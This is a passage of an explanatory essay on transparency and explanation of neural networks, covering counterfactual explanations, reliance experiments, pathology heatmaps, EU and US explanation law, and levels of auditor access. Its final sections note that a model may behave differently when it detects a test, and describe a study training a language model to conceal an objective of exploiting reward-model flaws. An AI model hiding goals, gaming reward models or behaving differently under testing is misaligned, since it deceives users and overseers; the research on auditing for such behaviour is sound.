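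This is a good answer to someone who wants a favour, but not to the applicant whose debt the clerk mistyped, who wants the lender to apply its own rule to the right number. The lender could offer everyone such a check without defeating any of its goals. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that design publicity takes the standpoint of society, or of a regulator acting for it, rather than that of a particular person. They also accept that consistency is only a first step towards fairness, since an employer can consistently reject everyone from a particular neighbourhood.

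### Can we judge a system without tracing how it works?

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that it is a mistake to call any computer system inscrutable. Somebody decided that the system was fit for a purpose, and others can examine why. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and how anyone knows the finished system meets the requirements. If the organisation won't answer, the obstacle is its power over the people affected rather than the complexity of the technology.

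Outsiders can also study a system's inputs, outputs and consequences. Kroll cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that estimates whether people under arrest will be arrested again. The investigators did not need to know how COMPAS calculated its scores to discover that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

Kroll is wary of demands that a system explain each output, because wrong outputs come with explanations too, and a plausible explanation may persuade people who already trust machines too much. Advertising companies often can't say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, yet they invest heavily in their systems because they can measure the results.

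However, design documents and results do not always show what a network relies on. Kroll's own example is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Kroll thinks evaluators should reject it, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. But clothes may correlate with income in the test data, so the model's results could look excellent. To check whether the model relies on clothes, evaluators would have to change that input and hold the others fixed. This is a causal experiment on the model, though it does not require tracing the calculation inside it.

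Creel describes a real case of the same problem. Google researchers generated pictures of the features an image-recognition network used to identify dumbbells. The pictures contained arms as well as dumbbells, probably because the training photographs often showed someone lifting them. Creel thinks the researchers would have been unlikely to discover this from the network's correct identifications alone.

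### When tests are enough

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that medicine often relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and that hospitals should insist on thorough testing instead.

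*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) develops this idea into a general theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable system, even if they don't know how the system produced it. A reliable system is one that would give true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time across an appropriate range of cases. Trust in a microscope is justified in a similar way, by the optical laws behind its design, the skill of its users and a community of scientists who can assess what those users report.

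Durán groups the signs of reliability into technical performance, sound scientific practice, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. He uses "transparency" only for access to the inner workings, so his title is misleading here. A developer who published all these signs would be transparent in the broader sense.

Durán also insists that accuracy alone does not make a system reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means the network always ranks members of one group above those of the other, and 0.5 is no better than chance. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the first result was genuine. Durán replies that criminality depends on laws and social circumstances,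 so a person's facial features cannot justify the belief that they are a criminal, however well the network scores.

Durán thinks that access to the network's inner workings would not have exposed this error. But anyone who learned that a verdict of "criminal" rested on the curve of a person's mouth would have an excellent reason to reject it. He concedes that supporters of explanation methods could make roughly this reply.

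Testing has a further limit, which Cappelen and Dever illustrate in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) with a network that detects stop signs. Training makes the network respond to some property that most of the stop-sign pictures had and most of the others lacked, and that property may be a pattern of pixels that no person would notice. Its match with stop signs in the pictures used so far gives little assurance that it will match them in new ones, and tiny changes to an image can make such systems fail. Test results support a prediction about new cases only if whatever produced the match is also present in those cases.

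The comparison with aspirin also needs care. A drug trial compares people who took the drug with similar people who did not, so it shows that the drug causes the improvement, even if nobody knows how. Checking a network's diagnoses against known answers shows only that the two agree. An equivalent trial of the network would compare patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not.

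Even a network that passed such a trial would sometimes be wrong, and a doctor has to decide when to overrule it. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it threatens two aims: ensuring that models work beyond the cases they were developed on, and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. Thorough testing directly serves the first aim but does less for the second, because a doctor cannot tell from an overall error rate whether a particular patient's result is wrong.

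### Why a cause is not yet a reason

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that "interpretability" has a precise enough meaning to be a useful goal, and recommends working directly on the problems that made people ask for it, such as justification. A causal path through a network shows how an output came about without showing that anyone should accept it.

Cappelen and Dever make a related argument with the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units, its roughly 150,000 connections and every number it calculated from her data. She points to one of the numbers, 13,483, and asks what it means for her creditworthiness, but the bank cannot tell her.

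Cappelen and Dever's diagnosis is that reasons have content. "She missed three payments" can be a reason because it is about something, whereas the number 13,483 on its own is not about anything. Following a tradition in the philosophy of language, they hold that content depends on relations to the outside world, such as the history that connects a word to a thing, so nobody will find it by looking only at the calculations inside a network. They add that people have always explained their decisions without knowing anything about their own neurons, which shows that giving reasons doesn't require knowledge of internal structure. They find it tempting to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant.

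That further step is doubtful. The labels in Lindsey and colleagues' graphs depend on texts outside the network, but without the activations nobody could have learned that the Texas features contributed to "Austin".

In the lender's case, a debt of 3 caused the refusal. Whether it was a good reason to refuse depends on how often people with such debts fail to repay, and on whether it is fair to judge them by their debt. The lender's records and stated goals bear on those questions, which no experiment on the network could settle. But the records cannot show that debt made the difference for this applicant. To justify the refusal to the applicant, the lender needs to show both that the debt caused it and that the debt was a good reason for it.

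Cappelen and Dever would not be satisfied with openness about testing either. They say Lucie is entitled to a reason that justifies her rejection, and that it is not enough to tell her that a reliable but incomprehensible algorithm made the decision.

### Understanding a system by using it

Páez denies that anyone can give true explanations of what deep networks do, and he proposes understanding as a more realistic aim. He tests understanding by whether people can use what they know about a system, for example to predict its output in a new case, work out how a different input would have changed the result, or repair the system.

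Researchers can measure understanding of this kind. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who showed people a system's advice with different kinds of explanation. People who saw only counterfactuals were no better than people who saw no explanation, either at identifying the decisive factor or at predicting the advice in new situations. People who saw rules were better at identifying the decisive factor, but not at predicting the advice.

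Páez recommends surrogate models, simple models that imitate a complex one. They are wrong in places, but he thinks they only need to be "true enough" for the user's purpose. Fleisher defends explanation methods on similar grounds, comparing them to the idealised models that scientists use to understand the world even though they misrepresent it.

A surrogate can teach people how a system generally behaves, but it may be wrong about the person who needs it most. For example, a surrogate based on debt alone would approve an applicant with a small debt and several missed payments, even though the system refused them. The ability to say what would have happened under different conditions is also what Woodward requires of a causal explanation, so Páez's proposal has more in common with causal explanation than his criticism of it suggests.

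### Using models that people can follow

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use inherently interpretable models, such as short rule lists or small decision trees, for high-stakes decisions. Such a model serves as its own explanation, so there is no separate account that could fail to match it. She cautions that this explanation covers only how the model works. A rule list that refuses loans to people with large debts, for example, does not show that debt causes default.

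The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate, but Rudin denies that this is always so, and the evidence supports her for some tasks. Páez describes a study in which Letham and colleagues (2015) built short lists of "if–then" rules to predict strokes. The lists did about as well as one more complex method and not much worse than two others. Páez presents the lists as surrogates, but Letham and colleagues derived the rules from patient data, not from another model, so the study is better evidence for Rudin's position than for his.

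For other tasks, choosing a transparent model means losing a lot of performance. Fleisher reported in 2022 that many developers saw a significant advantage for deep networks in recognising images, playing games and translating. For open-ended work with language, deep networks are now the only real option, since nobody has written a rule list that can hold a conversation or write software as current language models do. Rudin's advice applies mainly to decisions based on a modest number of meaningful facts, which include many decisions about loans, bail and medical risk.

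An organisation considering a simple model has to measure how much accuracy it would lose on its own task. If a simple model is one percentage point less accurate than a deep network, it will make 100 more mistakes about every 10,000 patients. A hospital might accept that because doctors can catch some mistakes in a model they can follow. But choosing a simple type of model doesn't guarantee that people can follow it, since a decision tree with thousands of branches is hardly easier to understand than a deep network.

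### Does transparency depend on causes after all?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, rejects the idea that we can set causes aside, and describes explainable AI as "causality in disguise". He sorts the questions people ask into six:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal mechanisms work?
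5. Why did it make this decision?
6. Why would the decision have been different for another input?

He argues that accurate answers to all six require a structural causal model of the relevant system. Such a model, M, lists the variables inside the system, V, and the outside influences on them, U. It also gives an equation for each inside variable and the probabilities of the outside influences, P(U).

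Karimi proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions, assuming that causes do not run in circles, no unmeasured factor influences several variables at once, and the outside influences are well defined. Karimi also proves that the true model is necessary, because anyone whose model differs from it in even one equation, or in P(U), will get at least one question wrong. This second result assumes that the questions are *separating*, meaning that any two different models under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six.

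The second theorem is less powerful than it sounds, because it follows almost immediately from a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees exactly with the true model, M. Under the separation assumption, any different model, M′, gives a different answer from M to at least one question, so its answer to that question is wrong by definition.

Karimi denies that this is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the theoretically best classifier, which engineers rarely have but can still try to approximate. That is a reasonable way to set a target. But an account of a network can get one question wrong and still answer the others correctly, and most people have only one or two questions. Someone who swapped the lender's two hidden units in their account of the network would be wrong about its internal mechanism but still right about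 every applicant.

His list also leaves out much of what transparency covers, including what the system is for, who chose to use it, and how often it is wrong. A lender doesn't need a causal model to count how many of its approved borrowers failed to repay. Karimi himself notes that two models can fit all the observed data equally well and still give different predictions about an intervention.

Karimi is more convincing about what happens when circumstances change. Loi and colleagues mention that a system tested on hospital data from Brazil may not perform as well in Japan. Causal relations tend to hold in a new setting better than correlations do, because the new setting usually changes only some of the mechanisms at work. A published error rate measures past performance, and anyone who relies on it somewhere else assumes that the relevant causes are the same there.

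He concedes that researchers can seldom discover the true causal model, since hidden common causes can mislead them and several causal models may fit the same data. He also accepts that correlations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge people need depends on what they want to do.

### What disclosure leaves undone

Transparency can also fail to achieve its aims. *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), by the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues that seeing inside a system does not mean understanding it or having the power to change it. An organisation can publish so much material that the important facts are hard to find, and even when people find them, nothing may change. Kroll, who favours openness, makes a similar point about authorities that have the evidence they need and fail to act on it.

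Critics of both disclosure and test results add that a person wronged in one case is owed an answer about that case. Suppose the lender publishes that 97 per cent of the people it refuses would have failed to repay. A refused applicant still cannot tell whether they are among the other 3 per cent, or whether the lender used the right information about them. Loi and colleagues would say the refusal is justified even if the prediction was wrong. But their argument assumes the lender followed its procedure, which can be checked only by looking at what happened in this case.

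The lender could answer the applicant without tracing the network. It could show them the information it used, correct any mistakes, and run the network again with a few relevant changes. This combines Creel's run transparency with simple interventions, and it would have quickly exposed the clerk's typing error.

### Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

Kroll observes that people do not understand how human beings reach their decisions either, and often accept a justification that has nothing to do with how the decision came about. Cappelen and Dever similarly point out that nobody has to examine their own brain to give a reason. If we demand that a lender trace a loan refusal through its neural network, we are asking for something no loan officer could provide about their own decisions.

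There is a case for asking more of neural networks than of people. A loan officer can answer follow-up questions, reconsider a mistake and take responsibility for it, but with a network these things happen only if its operators do them. A flaw in one network can also affect every applicant in the country, while loan officers tend to make different mistakes. Networks are also much easier to test. An operator can easily rerun a network with only the applicant's debt changed, whereas nobody can put a loan officer back in the same state of mind to repeat a decision that way. It is therefore not unfair to expect this test of networks alone.

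A stricter standard does harm when it keeps a better system out of use. Creel notes that doctors often distrust diagnostic devices that give no explanation and decline to use them even when the devices have been shown to reduce errors. Their patients then depend on human judgements that may be less accurate and whose real causes nobody can check.

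## What does each goal give the people who use a system or are affected by it?

A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a neural network has to decide whether to rely on it. When a lender has already relied on a network's output to refuse a loan, the applicant may want to contest the refusal or find out how to get a loan next time.

The same fact can help with one of these needs and be useless for another. An applicant can contest a missed payment that the lender recorded by mistake, but can do nothing now to undo one they really missed.

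### Do explanations show people when to rely on an output?

An explanation might help people notice when a system produced an output for bad reasons. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) think true causal explanations serve users best, because they show how a user's own inputs affect the output. To test whether explanations help, experimenters give people advice that is sometimes wrong and explain it to only some of them. They then compare how often each group follows good advice and rejects bad advice, a combination researchers call *appropriate reliance*.

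*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. They had help from a simple model, which predicted each price by multiplying features of the apartment, such as its floor area, by fixed numbers and adding up the results. Some participants saw those numbers, while others saw only the features and the prediction. Everyone got the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from what they could see of the model.

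The numbers were a complete causal explanation of every prediction. For example, each additional bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the numbers for a model with only two features were better at guessing what it would predict. But seeing the numbers did not help people catch the model's worst mistake, a prediction that was far too high for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000, yet participants who could see the numbers stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who could not.

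Participants who saw the model's workings may have had too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, some participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In the third, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The numbers also showed only how the prediction depended on bathrooms. Participants had to use what they knew about apartments to judge whether a third bathroom is worth that much in a one-bedroom apartment.

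In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in earlier studies that had seemed to favour explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people, even when they had its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with an AI 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent. Participants would have done best by always following the AI, so the study could not show that explanations help people spot its mistakes.

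In one study, 1,626 people did tasks at which the AI was about as accurate as a person. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88 per cent.

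For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious. Bansal and colleagues also analysed a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Only 17 people, about 5 per cent, mentioned using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning.

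Both studies predate chatbots that write fluent explanations, but newer results are similar. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that people did better on average with AI advice and explanations than with no AI, but the explanations added little to the advice alone. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average gain may be an overestimate.

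When explanations improve decisions, people may just be following the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate recommendations for different kinds of data. But the explanations had about the same effect on people's willingness to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

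Both results can be true. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and explanations lead people to follow it five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They will answer four more of the 80 questions correctly and one more of the other 20 incorrectly, for a net gain of three correct answers, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

Other experiments found that explanations increased compliance but not accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but their decisions were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article on the technology news site iStart, describes an experiment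 in which people screened real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. Recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding a prose explanation made them follow the AI more often without improving their decisions.

People may treat explanations as a sign of competence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 encouraged people to defer to it even when it was wrong. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) studied 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly made them less likely to be misled, but also encouraged overreliance by making the AI seem more competent and shifting responsibility onto it.

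Some evidence favours explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that lay people's answers about radiology reports agreed with an expert's more often when the AI's prediction came with an explanation. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review covering 20 studies of explainability, found that explanations increased trust and reliance in several of them, particularly in complex visual tasks. In others, explanations slowed people down or demanded more mental effort. Greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, so not all of these studies count in favour of explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which measures the effect of a prediction before revealing its explanation, concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

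Most of these experiments used highlighted words or written rationales, which may not be faithful to what the AI computed. Accurate causal explanations might work better, although the apartment model's numbers were perfectly accurate and still did not help people catch its mistake.

The experiments are also a poor guide to what people learn over years of use. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants found out the correct outcomes. None compared participants with and without this feedback. A doctor who finds out how each case turned out may gradually learn which outputs to doubt, perhaps with help from explanations.

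Someone deciding whether to rely on an output may benefit more from knowing where the system tends to fail than from knowing what caused the output. The note about the unusual apartment gave people this kind of knowledge. Seeing the AI's confidence helped people judge beer reviews as much as seeing both its confidence and highlighted words. A hospital could test a system on different kinds of patients and show doctors the error rate for patients similar to their own. This is a form of transparency, but doctors probably need the information when they make the decision. *Beyond Explainable AI* also recommends making users consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it.

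### When a heatmap looks right

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining slides of tissue, and neural networks can analyse scans of the same slides. Because the scans are so large, the network divides them into patches. In many systems, an attention layer gives each patch a weight, as attention layers in language networks do for words. The software then colours the patches by weight to make a heatmap. People who see the tumour in bright red may naturally conclude that the network based its prediction on it.

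Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that a plausible heatmap can highlight a tumour that has no effect on the prediction. Networks can learn to respond to the stain, the scanner's colours or pen marks. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a stain that only a specialist cancer hospital uses. The stain covers the whole slide, so removing the tumour would not change the prediction, even if the heatmap had highlighted it.

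A pathologist might still find the heatmap convincing, because tumours ought to matter to the prediction. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that confirmation bias can make people overestimate how well a model performs. Innani and colleagues therefore separate whether the highlighted tissue influences the prediction from whether it makes medical sense. If a heatmap highlights the edge of a slide and accurately shows what influenced the network, the pathologist has good reason to distrust the prediction.

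Finding out whether tissue affects a network's output requires changing the tissue in the image. Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, using networks that predict a breast cancer recurrence risk score. They built 14 versions, each with a different pre-trained network to process the image patches, and trained them on slides from 1,339 patients. On some slides, the attention was so diffuse that the heatmaps gave little idea of which tissue mattered.

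Kaczmarzyk and colleagues then removed the tumour from slides that the networks had rated high-risk. The predicted risk fell in every version, but the effect ranged from very small (0.12 standard deviations) to very large (1.77). When they kept only the tumour, the predictions of seven versions did not change significantly. The tumour did influence these networks, as a pathologist would hope, but the heatmaps could not have shown this or how much the versions differed.

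They also collected 120 patches, about two square millimetres of tissue, that raised the predicted risk when inserted into slides with lower ratings. The patches contained signs of aggressive cancer, such as dead tissue and dividing cells. This is good evidence of what the networks respond to, but, as Kaczmarzyk and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the same features cause cancer to return.

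A heatmap can mark the right tissue without showing which feature of that tissue mattered. *SCALE* (2026) notes that the relevant features may be spread across a whole slide, and works towards counterfactual explanations for entire slides instead. Heatmaps also do not show whether a system suits a particular hospital. Innani and colleagues point out that a company can provide heatmaps for every slide without disclosing which patients' data it used to train the system. They cite a panel of 37 experts that rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based cancer markers, but explainability only as recommended.

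### How can a person get a different decision next time?

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactuals instead of an account of a network's inner workings. In their example, a lender tells someone whose income is £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They think such statements can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

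The search for a counterfactual resembles training in reverse. Training adjusts the weights to fit the examples, whereas the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data. It looks for the altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + D(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the network's output for the altered data x′, and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises the difference between f(x′) and y′, and D penalises the distance between the altered and actual data. The program gradually increases λ, which gives the first term more weight, until the output is close enough to y′.

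Someone has to decide how to measure the distance D, because one missed payment and one unit of debt are not obviously changes of the same size. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

Suppose another applicant to the lender has a debt of 1.5 and four missed payments. Then h1 is 0.5, h2 is 1.5 and the score is 2, so the network refuses the loan. If debt changes in steps of 0.1, each of the following changes would be enough for approval:

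| Change | New score | Distance if each input typically varies by 1 | Distance if debt typically varies by 0.1 and missed payments by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Debt of 1.4 and three missed payments | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Two missed payments | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The nearest counterfactual is a lower debt under the first way of measuring distance and fewer missed payments under the second. All three counterfactuals are true, and a search program may find any of them depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering people several, chosen partly by what those people can change. This applicant can still reduce their debt but can no longer make the missed payments on time.

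A badly chosen distance measure can also produce nonsensical results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade averages, entrance test scores and race. They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average predicted grade. When the distance measure did not adjust for how much each input varies, the search produced a grade average of 8.4 for one student, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the adjustment, the grade averages were realistic.

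The adjusted results also show that a counterfactual can be valuable even when it fails as advice. The network would have given one black student an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the test. The student cannot act on this, but has strong grounds to contest the prediction. The counterfactuals for white students did not include race, so those students would not have learned that the network used it.

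Acting on a counterfactual can have effects that the search for it leaves out. Wachter and colleagues treat the inputs as independent, so changing one leaves the others as they were. But someone who pays off debt may then miss a bill, and someone who moves to a better-paid job may lose credit for years with the same employer. Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate causal models of people's circumstances are hard to build, and that counterfactuals also help people find mistakes in their data. Independence is a sensible assumption for finding mistakes, since a clerk who mistypes a debt doesn't change anything else, but it is much less safe for recourse, where people change their circumstances to get a different decision.

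Changing an input may also have no effect on the outcome the network was trained to predict. In another example, Wachter and colleagues trained a network to estimate the risk of diabetes. It would have given one woman a risk score of about 0.5 if her insulin reading had been 154.3. Treatment that changed the reading might change the score without changing her risk of diabetes. Wachter and colleagues accept that doctors choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model.

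Counterfactual explanations describe the current model, so a lender that retrains its network may refuse an applicant who did exactly what the lender recommended. The lender could prevent this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. It could also test realistic plans, including what would happen if paying off debt led the applicant to miss another bill.

Transparency can help people before they apply. If the lender publishes that it refuses everyone with a debt of 2 or more, people can reduce their debts first, whereas they usually get a personal counterfactual only after a refusal. A large network may have no rule short enough to publish, and then people can learn what to change only by having someone run the network on their own data.

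### What does the law give someone who contests a decision?

To contest a decision, people need to know which data about them the organisation used and how those data affected the result. They also need someone who can change the outcome. Innani and colleagues describe this as a property of the workflow around a system, which must let patients request a new review and doctors override an output. For example, explaining a wrongly refused loan would achieve little if nobody at the lender had the authority to reverse the refusal.

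Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice took a different view in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people subject to certain automated decisions are entitled to under the GDPR.

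The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

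The ruling therefore requires a description of the procedure as applied to a particular person, and allows what-if information as one way to provide it. The lender could not satisfy it by sending the applicant the formulas for h1 and h2. The lender would probably do better to state the applicant's recorded debt and missed payments, and explain that the network refuses anyone with a debt of 2 or more.

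A company cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output, if the Act lists the system's use as high-risk. Listed uses include judging creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because its use is listed, so Article 86 does not cover it.

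Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role requires a description of the procedure. The "main elements" could include the factors that made the difference, but the article does not expressly require causes or counterfactuals.

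Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the date for Article 86. This delay could make the right difficult to use until those rules apply, so anyone who wants to rely on it may need to check the Act's latest amendments.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just state that the applicant's score was too low, and the reasons must be factors it actually considered. This comes closer to requiring a causal explanation than either European rule does. But the official commentary on the regulation does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so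 "length of residence" can be an acceptable reason. Lenders also do not have to say what would have changed the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in 2022 guidance that these duties also apply to lenders who use complex algorithms, and that a lender could not excuse itself by arguing that its model was too complicated to explain. In 2023 it issued further guidance warning lenders not to tick the closest reason on a sample form if it did not reflect the real one. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the current status of any they rely on. Withdrawing guidance does not remove the duties, which come from the Act and Regulation B.

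Lenders still have to work out which reasons to give. For credit scoring systems, the official commentary allows lenders to compare the refused applicant with others, such as those who only just qualified, and list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the others' average. This is a kind of feature attribution, so it can name factors that made no difference to the decision, such as the original applicant's two missed payments. The lender could catch this by running the network again without the missed payments before sending the letter.

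## What does each goal give auditors and regulators?

Auditors and regulators usually have wider questions than an applicant who contests a single refusal. They mainly need transparency to find patterns across many outputs and to check whether a developer's claims are true. They need causal explanation when they investigate why a particular failure happened.

An auditor may suspect that the lender refuses people from one neighbourhood more often than people elsewhere with the same finances. To check, the auditor needs records of many applications and decisions, or permission to submit many invented applications.

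To check a claim, an auditor has to see the evidence behind it. If a lender states that 97 per cent of the people it refuses would have failed to repay, the auditor cannot confirm this from the lender's repayment records, because those people never received a loan. The lender must have estimated the figure, so the auditor needs to know how it made the estimate.

Suppose the lender refuses someone with no debt and no missed payments, whose score should be 0. No published error rate will explain this refusal, so the auditor has to rerun the application with the data the lender recorded, then with the correct data, then on the version of the network that was running that day, until one of these changes accounts for it.

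These inquiries overlap. An auditor who finds that the lender refuses applicants from one neighbourhood more often will want to know why. If the network takes postcodes as an input, the auditor can change the postcode on a sample of applications, keep everything else the same, and count how many decisions change.

### How much access does an auditor need?

The access a developer gives auditors limits what they can establish. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The table applies them to the lender.

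| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Submit test applications and read the decisions |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as certain activations | See that h1 is 2 and h2 is 1 for a refused applicant |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Set h1 to 0, or prove that a debt of 2 always leads to refusal |
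| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Find out who chose the threshold for refusal, and why |

Auditors with black-box access can find inputs that make a system fail, but they cannot prove that it never fails, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They also cannot study the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it.

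Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor who can only query the model has to compare its answers, but one who can also see its activations can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model may not represent the user's politics at all. That failure is better evidence against this kind of pandering than a set of harmless answers, though it isn't proof, since a better classifier might have succeeded.

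Outside-the-box access helps auditors trace a problem to a decision someone made. For example, Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. Auditors who know which tests a developer has already run can also focus on others.

A model's owner can produce post-hoc explanations that make harmful decisions look harmless, so auditors should not accept an explanation as evidence until they have tested it on the model.

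*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system and work on any type of model. Broader access could expose trade secrets or help attackers exploit weaknesses. Even white-box access typically does not include the training data, so auditors who can inspect every weight may still be unable to find a problem's source.

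This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because a minimum may not be enough. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in saying that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the test cases can change a model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

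Casper and colleagues think developers can give auditors more access without much risk of leaks. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't release the model's weights, or work at a secure site on the developer's premises. The researchers compare these arrangements with nuclear facilities, which admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and with financial auditors, who see confidential accounts under strict legal duties.

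### The search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested what auditors can discover with different levels of access to a model. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

The model's objective was, in effect, to produce whatever answers reward models would score highly, even if those answers were worse for the user. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

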